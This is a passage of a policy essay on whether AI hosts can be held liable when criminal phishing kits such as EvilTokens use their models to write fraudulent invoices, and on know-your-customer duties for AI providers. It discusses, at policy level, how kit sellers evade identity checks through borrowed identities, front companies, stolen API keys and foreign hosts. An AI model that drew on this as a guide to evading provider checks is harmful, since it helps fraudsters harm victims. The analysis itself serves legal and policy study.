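A fraud victim can sue a provider that knew nothing of the crime or the kit, because negligence depends on whether a reasonable company would have behaved differently. The victim must prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. All four are difficult to prove for someone who has paid a forged invoice, and the last may be the hardest.

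Suppose EvilTokens drafted an email that persuaded a company's accounts clerk to send $130,000 to a criminal's bank account. That is the average loss in the FBI complaints that Microsoft linked to the service. Suppose too that the kit's sellers had opened an ordinary account with the host under a false name, and that the host had asked only for their card details.

### Duty to a stranger

Under American law, people generally have a duty to take care that their own conduct does not injure others, but no duty to stop a third person from doing so. The exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as a jailer's with a prisoner or, since California's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976, a therapist's with a patient who threatens somebody. No court has clearly recognized such a relationship between an AI host and its customer, and the defrauded company has no relationship with the host.

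Banks are the closest comparison, because they also open accounts for people who turn out to be criminals. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a fraudster had opened an account under a business name that included "Bear Stearns", the name of an investment bank. A victim who sent money to the account argued that Wachovia should have been suspicious. A federal appeals court, applying Virginia law, held that a bank owes no duty of care to people who are not its customers. The next year, in *Huggins v. Citibank*, South Carolina's highest court rejected a claim for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud". The court accepted that issuing credit cards carelessly would foreseeably hurt people, but held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty.

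Some courts, however, have recognised a duty to people whose identities are stolen. In *Patrick v. Union State Bank* (1996), Alabama's Supreme Court allowed a claim by a woman whom the police had arrested over bad cheques after an impostor opened an account in her name. In *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007), a federal court in Tennessee recognised a similar duty to check credit card applications. The equivalent person in a case about a kit would be whoever's name the sellers used to sign up with the host. The company that paid the invoice would still be a stranger to the host.

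The victim's better argument is that the host took part in the fraud, since its computers wrote the email. New York's highest court considered a comparable claim in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), brought by relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns. It held that the gun makers owed the victims no duty, partly because so many people stood between maker and shooter. It also said that a duty depends on whether the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim makes it best placed to prevent the harm. A host that deals directly with the kit seller and can read every request would be better placed to do that than a gun maker.

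It is not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm at all, according to Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

### Breach and the cost of checking customers

If there is a duty, the victim must show that the host was careless. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

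In this invented example, a host opens 100,000 accounts a year, and checking a customer's identity costs $10, including the business lost when honest people give up halfway. Kit sellers open 20 of those accounts, and each leads to $500,000 in losses. Checks would keep out five of the 20, and the other 15 would get through with good forgeries, hired frontmen or stolen keys.

Checking everybody costs $1 million and prevents five times $500,000, or $2.5 million. The host that skips the checks is careless.

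That assumes the five rejected sellers give up. If four of them open accounts with a competitor that doesn't check its customers, and do the same damage from there, the checks prevent only $500,000 of losses but still cost $1 million. With these numbers, skipping the checks is reasonable if more than three of the five switch.

A narrower precaution may avoid the objection. Suppose the host checks only the 5,000 new accounts whose holders want to process text in bulk, at $50 each, and catches three of the five.

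| Precaution (invented numbers) | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if nobody switches | If four in five switch | If every host checks and one in five still finds a way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100,000 accounts | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Check 5,000 bulk users | $250,000 | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

The cheaper check is worth its cost in every column. The Hand test applies to each omitted precaution separately, so a victim's lawyer would look for the cheapest one that would have worked.

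Even if few of its competitors check customers, a host could still be found negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners had not yet fitted radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be careless. A radio protects the tug that carries it whatever other tugs do, whereas a customer check protects the public much less if criminals can turn to a host that does none. A court judging one host at a time may therefore reasonably excuse each of them in turn. A legislature can require all hosts to check customers at once, and many American courts would then treat breaking the statute as negligence in itself, provided that the law was meant to protect people like the victim.

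Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and no one knows how many kit sellers hold accounts with a given host. In practice, a jury would hear experts from both sides and decide what seemed reasonable.

### The criminal in between

The victim must next show that the loss would not have happened if the host had taken care, which raises the switching problem again. The host will argue that the sellers would have switched to another provider immediately, since many companies serve the same Llama models. The victim will reply that this host's model wrote the email, and that a careless supplier should not escape liability because another would have been just as careless. It is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer.

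EvilTokens raises a further difficulty because the criminals used the models only after the break-in. The host could therefore argue that the criminals already had everything they needed. That argument is weaker than it sounds for invoice fraud, where most of the work is finding the right payment and imitating the right person, but the victim would need evidence that the model, rather than the kit buyer, did that work.

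Negligence also requires proximate cause, which limits liability to consequences closely enough connected to the carelessness. Older decisions often held that someone else's deliberate crime breaks that connection. Under the modern rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges and scholars, it does not if the chance of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers stole chemicals from an unsecured school laboratory, and an eight-year-old who found them was burned. New York's highest court held the school liable despite the theft, because chemicals are locked up precisely because children may take them.

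The same reasoning would apply to a host that failed to check its customers, since the checks exist to keep criminals out. Once a court accepts that the host had a duty, the intervening crime is therefore less of an obstacle to liability than it first appears. The host's distance from the harm could still matter, because the sellers passed the service to buyers and possibly to affiliates running their own panels.

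A successful claim may still recover little. If the clerk changed a supplier's bank details without telephoning the supplier, courts in most states would reduce the award. Some states also let the jury assign part of the blame to the criminal, who may never appear in court, so that the host pays only its own share. Others do not let a negligent defendant reduce its share by blaming the criminal it should have guarded against. If Section 230 covers the claim, the host does not need any of these defenses.

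### Money as the only loss

Negligence law compensates people for injuries, damaged property and the financial losses that result from them. It mostly does not compensate a stranger who has lost only money, because judges worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to endless claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court accepted that businesses had lost customers when a leak at a gas storage facility drove thousands of residents out of the neighbourhood, but it rejected the businesses' claims.

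The company that paid the forged invoice has lost $130,000 and nothing else, so it meets this rule head-on.

Some courts make exceptions and allow negligence suits over financial losses caused by criminals. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees of a medical group sue after hackers stole data on 62,000 current and former employees and used it to file false tax returns. But UPMC had required its employees to provide that data, and an AI host has no such relationship with its customers' victims. A victim's best argument is probably that a fraud has an identifiable target and a known amount, which removes much of the worry about endless claims.

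The rule leads to strange results. If a kit's agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would not face this objection, but a retired couple who lost their savings to the same agent would. Courts disagree about the cases in between, such as when an attacker wipes a victim's files.

Other countries differ on this question. English courts also refuse most claims by strangers for purely financial loss, and Germany's civil code protects a list of interests that does not include wealth as such. French law has no general bar on such claims, so a French case could focus on fault and causation instead.

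### Defective products

Product liability is another way to sue without proving knowledge. In the United States, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But these claims also usually fail when the loss is purely financial, and there is an older dispute over whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the campaign group offers to state legislatures, describes the results for software and AI as inconsistent. Courts have begun to allow such claims over AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that a Florida judge allowed a product liability claim, among others, against Character Technologies.

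In that case the plaintiff objected to how the chatbot treated its own user. In a criminal kit the model does what its user wants, so a victim would have to explain what was wrong with it. American courts often require a claimant to describe a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. A victim could easily describe a model that refuses instructions to rate a mailbox's owner as a fraud target, but would find it much harder to describe one that summarises mail for an accountant but not for a thief when their requests look alike.

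The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and programs that customers use over a network, so a hosted model counts. The directive treats the developer as the manufacturer, and liability does not depend on fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

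Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Deliberate fraud fits poorly here, because the preamble's examples of such misuse are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. However, a manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the damage. A court can also order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case.

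The directive restricts who can claim and for what, which is a problem for phishing victims. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, which rules out nearly all the organisations that EvilTokens hit. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes property and data used only for work. According to the preamble, purely financial loss and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

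Under the directive, a person who lost savings to a forged email would recover nothing. If a kit's agent wiped someone's family photographs, the directive would cover that kind of loss, and the victim could then argue that the product was defective.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A manufacturer that builds excluded software into a commercial product is liable for defects that come from it.

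A claim over EvilTokens would probably have failed on timing anyway. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models came out in 2024, so the old directive applies to them unless a later change was substantial enough to make them new products.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept national rules on fault but let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could also have helped victims recover financial losses where national law compensates them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. It did so later that year, leaving European fraud victims to rely on national negligence law.

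### Proposals in Congress and the states

American politicians of both parties now say that AI companies should pay for harm. Eastland names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks among those who think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But according to the news site The Fulcrum, the White House's framework for federal legislation holds that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. These positions are compatible if the administration wants developers to be liable for agents that cause harm against their users' wishes. An agent in a criminal kit does what its user wants, so the framework would protect its developer.

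In September 2026, Senate leaders were negotiating a broader duty. The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz has described these risks as biological or nuclear. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the bill would apply only to the most advanced models and would override state AI laws. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable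 steps. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text.

This draft bill would not help our accounts clerk. Invoice fraud is not a catastrophe as the bill defines it, the models in EvilTokens were small and cheap, and under the reported terms the government, not victims, would enforce the duty. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying Reuters in *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to become law because President Trump had hinted that he would not sign new AI rules.

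The House proposal addresses the duty problem more directly. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Third parties include people who have no contract with the developer, such as fraud victims. A discussion draft is a request for comments and has no legal effect. How much the proposal would help fraud victims would depend on whether it covers purely financial loss and whether "misconduct" by an agent includes obeying a criminal.

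Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* says the bill targets misuse of advanced models, which might include their use in criminal kits.

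Two other Senate texts cover ordinary losses more fully. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems and let private individuals sue as well as attorneys general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, lists four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Senator Marsha Blackburn put similar provisions in her Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), reads the draft as imposing a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, including financial harm. Covering financial harm would help a phishing victim more than anything in the Senate leaders' draft.

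Congress may take up these proposals again in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among their plans. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

State law has changed less than one might expect from the number of bills. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still raise every other defence, including those about causation and foreseeability. The main state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address catastrophic risk and give victims no right to sue. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would go further for the companies it covers.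 According to its one-page summary (2026), it would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, and would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together. All of these state measures depend on Congress not preempting them. A House draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

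### Whether the provider should pay

Economists would say that a host sells to kit sellers too cheaply because somebody else bears the damage. Groq has charged about five cents per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) for Llama 3.1 8B. At that price, reading a victim's 5,000 emails, averaging 500 tokens each, would earn the host about 13 cents. Liability would make the victim's loss a cost to the host, which would then look for the cheapest way to reduce it. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a fraud written by a hosted model, that could be the host, but a clerk who could check the payment by phone is also a strong candidate.

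Liability also needs no regulator to write detailed rules in advance, which is part of its appeal to opponents of regulation. The draft statute in Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, aims to reinforce the common law as a way of governing AI while pausing other state rules. Others want courts to have stronger tools. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks companies would not currently be held liable for what their systems do. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is the right framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to third parties. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in testimony to senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse in particular.

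Critics answer that victims will rarely know whom to sue, because a forged email does not show which model wrote it. The American telecommunications agency NTIA noted that people harmed by AI systems struggle to prove the harm, or even to recognise it. Researchers identified the models behind EvilTokens only because they could take the kit apart. Disclosure orders help victims who already have a defendant. For other victims, the most likely source of evidence is a seizure like Microsoft's, so liability depends more on investigators than its supporters tend to admit.

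Some also fear that small hosts would close, because a verification system costs about as much to write for 1,000 customers as for a million, and one large judgment could bankrupt a small company. The usual answer is to limit liability to the largest developers, as the Future of Life Institute's bills do. This protects start-ups, but kit sellers then move to small hosts serving small models, which were good enough for EvilTokens.

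Large hosts would react too, by turning away many people who have done nothing wrong, probably starting with those who have foreign papers or no credit history. A host earns only a thin margin from each honest customer and none of the wider benefit of what that customer does with the model, so it would not risk a $130,000 claim to serve a doubtful one. I think this is the best argument against strict liability for hosts. The problem would be smaller under negligence, because a host that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the criminals who get through.

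Finally, the people who committed the fraud are usually judgment-proof, with no money a court can reach. Critics think it unfair to make the host pay for the whole loss when it played a small part in the crime. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), by Douglas Lichtman and Eric Posner, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that an intermediary should be liable when the wrongdoers are beyond the law's reach and the intermediary is well placed to detect or deter them. Letting juries assign the host a share of the blame is a workable compromise, though it leaves victims to absorb the criminal's share.

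Resellers can be judgment-proof as well. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that liability gives people too little incentive to take care when the harm they might cause exceeds their assets, and a two-person company reselling API access fits that description. His remedies included requiring such businesses to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital. An insurer would want to know who the reseller's customers were before it set a premium.

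## What a know-your-customer duty would require of an AI provider

A know-your-customer duty would require a provider to ask who its customers are, even if no insurer asked and no lawsuit was likely. The term comes from banking, and people who want to apply it to AI are often thinking of only one part of what banks do.

### Four duties under one name

The simplest part is identification, in which customers state who they are. A bank in the United States asks an individual for a name, date of birth, address and identification number. An AI provider identifies customers through its sign-up form, which usually asks for an email address and a payment card. A criminal can invent an email address and pay with a stolen card.

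Verification means checking those claims against something the customer did not write, such as a passport, a credit file or a company register. American rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, so a bank that accepts a convincing forgery has not necessarily broken them. For an API account, the check might be a passport and a live selfie, plus a registration number if the customer is a company. Company accounts are more complicated because one verified employee can create keys that hundreds of colleagues and programs then use.

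A bank must also assess risk, which starts with understanding what the account is for. A bank that has recorded a florist's expected income as $20,000 a month has a reason to ask questions when the florist wires $200,000 abroad. An AI provider could ask what a customer is building, how much text it will process and whose text it is. Kit sellers would lie, sometimes convincingly. The operators of EvilTokens could have described an email assistant for finance teams, and their traffic, thousands of business emails in batches, would have fitted that description. They would have found it harder to show that the mailbox owners had consented.

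Finally, a bank sometimes has to look beyond its customer to other people. When a company opens an account, American banks have generally had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least a quarter of it and whoever controls it. A bank does not normally have to identify its customer's own customers, such as a supermarket's shoppers. The rules are stricter when the customer is a foreign bank. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, does not expect a bank to check all of the foreign bank's customers. But if those customers can operate the account directly, the foreign bank must have checked them and be able to hand over the results.

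Most businesses that buy API access resemble the supermarket. An accountant's program may send invoices to a model, but the accountant's clients never instruct the model. A reseller's customers can ask the model for anything, so a reseller's account is like the foreign bank's. A sensible duty to look through an account to the people behind it would therefore depend on how freely outsiders can direct the model. A shop's chatbot that answers only questions about deliveries would need little scrutiny.

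### From rented servers to AI

American officials first wanted identity checks on computing because hackers were renting servers. Russian and Chinese hackers who rented from US companies could attack from American internet addresses, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, connect the order to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Industry opposition then stalled the rules.

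The idea reached AI policy in 2023. Microsoft suggested it, and Egan and Heim (2023) then worked out a scheme, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, for the companies that rent out the computers on which developers train models. They reasoned that nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, whereas a cloud company can cut a customer off at any time and already counts each customer's chip-hours for billing. The scheme would apply only to customers above a threshold of total computation, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would gather information on these customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to build the expertise to run the scheme, and other countries to adopt matching rules.

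Know-your-customer proposals based on computing thresholds focused on who trains powerful models and did not cover running them. Kit sellers use far too little computation to reach any such threshold. The smaller Llama model in EvilTokens needs roughly 16 billion operations to process one token. Reading a victim's 5,000 emails, at 500 tokens each, takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and reading all 12,000 inboxes that Microsoft linked to EvilTokens would take about 5 × 10²⁰. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting training runs, about 200,000 times as many.

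In January 2024 the Commerce Department combined the two ideas in a draft regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" to write and follow a customer identification programme. Such services rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The draft clearly covers a company that rents out a server for running a downloaded model, but whether it covers one that sells only API access is less clear. Groq's API customers send text to a model and install nothing, which seems to put Groq outside the definition. But the department interprets the definition broadly in its commentary, including proxy services and content delivery networks, whose customers also install little or nothing.

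Under the draft, a provider would have to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. Cloud companies normally asked only for an email address and a payment method. Providers would also need the same details for anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it. If five partners each owned 20 per cent, none would meet the ownership test, but any who ran the business would meet the control test. The department left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome.

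Verification would apply only to foreigners, because the 2021 order was about foreign hackers. A provider could accept an American customer's details without checking them, so a kit seller who gave a plausible American address might never have to show a document. The department evidently saw this problem, since it asked the public whether the data would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

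Under the draft, an American reseller would count as a provider and have to run its own programme or adopt its supplier's by agreement. The department has less power over foreign resellers, so it would make their American suppliers responsible for them. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a supplier would have to end its relationship with a foreign reseller that did not comply, and produce the reseller's written programme within ten days if the department asked for it. Each year the supplier would certify that its own programme and its resellers' programmes were up to date, and state how often it had failed to verify a customer. Providers would keep records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. A company with a good enough programme for detecting and deterring abuse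 could apply for an exemption from the identity rules, which suggests the department saw abuse detection as a possible substitute.

The regulation was still only a proposal in December 2026. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo, writing that day, expected final rules before the end of the year, but none came. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the department as processing the responses, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which was the basis for the draft's duties on foreign resellers and its reporting requirements for AI training. The 2021 order still stands. A March 2026 Federal Register notice lists both orders and marks only the 2023 one as revoked, so the department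 could still finish the part about verifying foreign customers.

A more recent regulation is mainly meant to find companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, makes data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters investigate who owns their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's licence requirement for data centres starts at 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a kit like EvilTokens could run on a handful.

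### Identity laws already in force

The European Union has a narrower duty for online marketplaces, from which small marketplaces are exempt. Under Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, a marketplace must obtain a trader's name, contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade-register number before the trader may sell to consumers. The trader must also promise to offer only what EU law allows. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check the information, using free official databases or supporting documents, and must suspend a trader who fails to correct false details. It must delete the information six months after the contract ends.

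Article 30 protects buyers from sellers who would otherwise be untraceable. It doesn't cover a host's API customers, because they are buyers and the host is selling its own service. It could apply to a marketplace where other people sell chatbots and agents to consumers. EvilTokens' operators sold through Telegram to other criminals, who would hardly count as consumers under the act.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires internet access, telephone, messaging and publishing services to obtain users' real identities and to refuse service to anyone who will not give them. Rules on AI-generated media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service, and to block unverified users from publishing through their services. A mobile number can be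 enough because Chinese carriers must register each SIM card to a named person.

The check takes each AI service little effort because the carrier has already identified the subscriber. But it is reliable only if the subscriber is the person using the phone number. A 2022 Chinese law against telecom and online fraud prohibits people from selling or lending their SIM cards, bank accounts and internet accounts, so lawmakers evidently thought that registered users were passing them to criminals.

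### What providers ask for now

American law does not require AI providers to verify their API customers. OpenAI and Anthropic verify some of them anyway, mostly those who want the most capable models.

Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves before they can use its most advanced models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to keep out malicious developers and tie each developer to one organisation. The check takes a few minutes and accepts physical identity documents but not digital ones, according to 凤凰网's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026). One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) describes this limit as a barrier to hoarding accounts for resale, since verifying 100 accounts at once would take 100 documents.

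The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check verifies the organisation but not the individual users. It also doesn't cover older and smaller models, so the use of GPT-4o-mini in EvilTokens would probably not have required verification.

OpenAI has a separate programme for security workers called Trusted Access for Cyber. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check, and that those who do not meet the requirements keep ordinary access. OpenAI also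 requires individual members to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. Organisations apply on a form that asks who they are and what they will use the models for. OpenAI acknowledges there that these measures will probably not prevent all misuse.

Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July 2026 to let it ask some users for a selfie and a passport or driving licence, to be checked by an outside company, Persona. A spokesperson said the checks would affect a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). 虎嗅网 expects the checks to spread as agents take on more complex tasks.

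Anthropic's programme for security work comes closest to a bank's full procedure. *Cyber Verification Program* describes how verified users meet fewer of the refusals and filters that normally block such work on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
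|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

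Individuals show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they do, and the higher tiers require evidence of it. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive-security certificates and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

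Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. An organisation that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service, and approval depends on how much control those customers have. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the organisation's staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work. It also accepts them for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. Banks draw a similar distinction between a supermarket's shoppers and people who can operate someone else's account.

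### How the duty would work on the five routes

If a legislature required every host to verify all its API customers, including those who buy through resellers, the duty would be most effective against kit sellers who open their own accounts, as the seller of the Grok-based WormGPT probably did. That seller would have to show an identity document, and would need someone else's to open a new account after a ban. Police who found an API key on a kit's seized server would have a name to start from, where today they might get an email address and a stolen card number.

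Verifying customers does not prevent the use of stolen keys, because those keys belong to genuine customers. Rules about the keys would help more. Organisations in Anthropic's programme must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys at all. Under a seven-day limit, most of the keys that thieves found in an old configuration file would no longer work. A thief with a new key could still run up about $320,000 in charges before it expired, based on Sysdig's estimate that a theft of cloud credentials could cost $46,000 a day.

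A lawful reseller such as OpenRouter could check its own customers and keep the records, as the 2024 draft would require of cloud resellers. Unauthorised resellers are a harder problem, because the provider doesn't know that they have customers to check. Limits like OpenAI's 90-day rule make it more expensive to build up a stock of accounts, but resellers who steal their access, as those in the Storm-2139 case allegedly did, avoid that cost. A provider also can't identify users through every reseller. About 1,000 people used EvilTokens, and no provider could have learned their names by asking its operators.

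For open-weight models, the duty would fall on the host, since the developer has no customer to verify. Groq could check its customers, but a kit seller could avoid the check by running the same Llama model through a host in another country. The 2024 draft would not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies.

A kit seller who runs the model on rented servers has no AI provider, but the company that rents out the servers could verify who is paying. The 2024 draft is therefore more useful here than rules aimed at API providers. The draft would not affect someone who runs the smaller Llama model on a good home computer.

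### Forgeries, leaks and people shut out

Some commenters on the American cloud rules predicted that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers would avoid them. Microsoft's experience supports this prediction, since the 580 fraudulent accounts in its May 2026 suit were with a service that vouches for software makers. Forged documents have also become cheap. In 2024 the news site 404 Media passed the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a $15 fake document generated by a website.

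Physical documents and live selfies make that trick harder, but a kit seller can still pay someone to verify with their own passport and face. The seller can also use a front company. If a hired director holds all the shares on paper, an ownership check may find only the director.

Supporters reply that imperfect checks can still be useful because they make it more expensive to open accounts and replace banned ones. The effect depends on how much a kit earns. Suppose a borrowed identity costs $500 and lasts a week before the provider closes the account. EvilTokens, which took in about $1.1 million in five months, would have spent roughly $11,000 on identities, or one per cent of its income. The seller of the first WormGPT, who took in about $28,000 in two months, would have spent around $4,500, or a sixth. Identity checks would therefore put more pressure on small sellers than on the ones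 who do the most harm. Even with large sellers, though, investigators could question the people paid to lend their identities about who hired them.

Stores of identity documents also attract thieves. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) cites the theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a server belonging to a contractor for municipal recycling centres. That breach shows the danger of gathering personal data in one place, though it did not involve an identity check. A closer example is the chat service Discord, which disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had gained access, through an outside contractor, to images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts also support appeals and use an outside company.

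A provider can reduce this danger by keeping the result of a check instead of the document. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI does this for age checks on ChatGPT and learns only that the user is an adult. Since July 2025, China's state identity service has been able to confirm a user to a platform without sharing their name, though the state then holds the data. This protection conflicts with one of the main reasons for the duty. If nobody keeps a record connecting the account to a person, the police have no record to request when the account turns out to belong to a kit seller. The compromise is to keep the record for a limited time, as the 2024 draft and Article 30 both do, and preferably to store it separately from the customer's requests.

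Allison and Triolo expected even American allies to resist rules that make US companies collect detailed information on their citizens, and noted that French experts had raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

The checks also exclude honest people. OpenAI accepts documents only from certain countries. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, so an independent researcher who wants to write exploits has to join or form an organisation that qualifies. Safety research depends partly on independent researchers, and some of them have good reasons not to give their names to a large company. The effect is softened because rejected applicants can try again after seven days and keep access to the ordinary models in the meantime. The 2024 draft would have required every cloud company to have a procedure for customers who could not produce the usual documents, and a remedy for legitimate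 customers who failed the check. A legal duty should include similar provisions, because a company that faces penalties only for admitting criminals will reject too many researchers.

### Every customer, or only some

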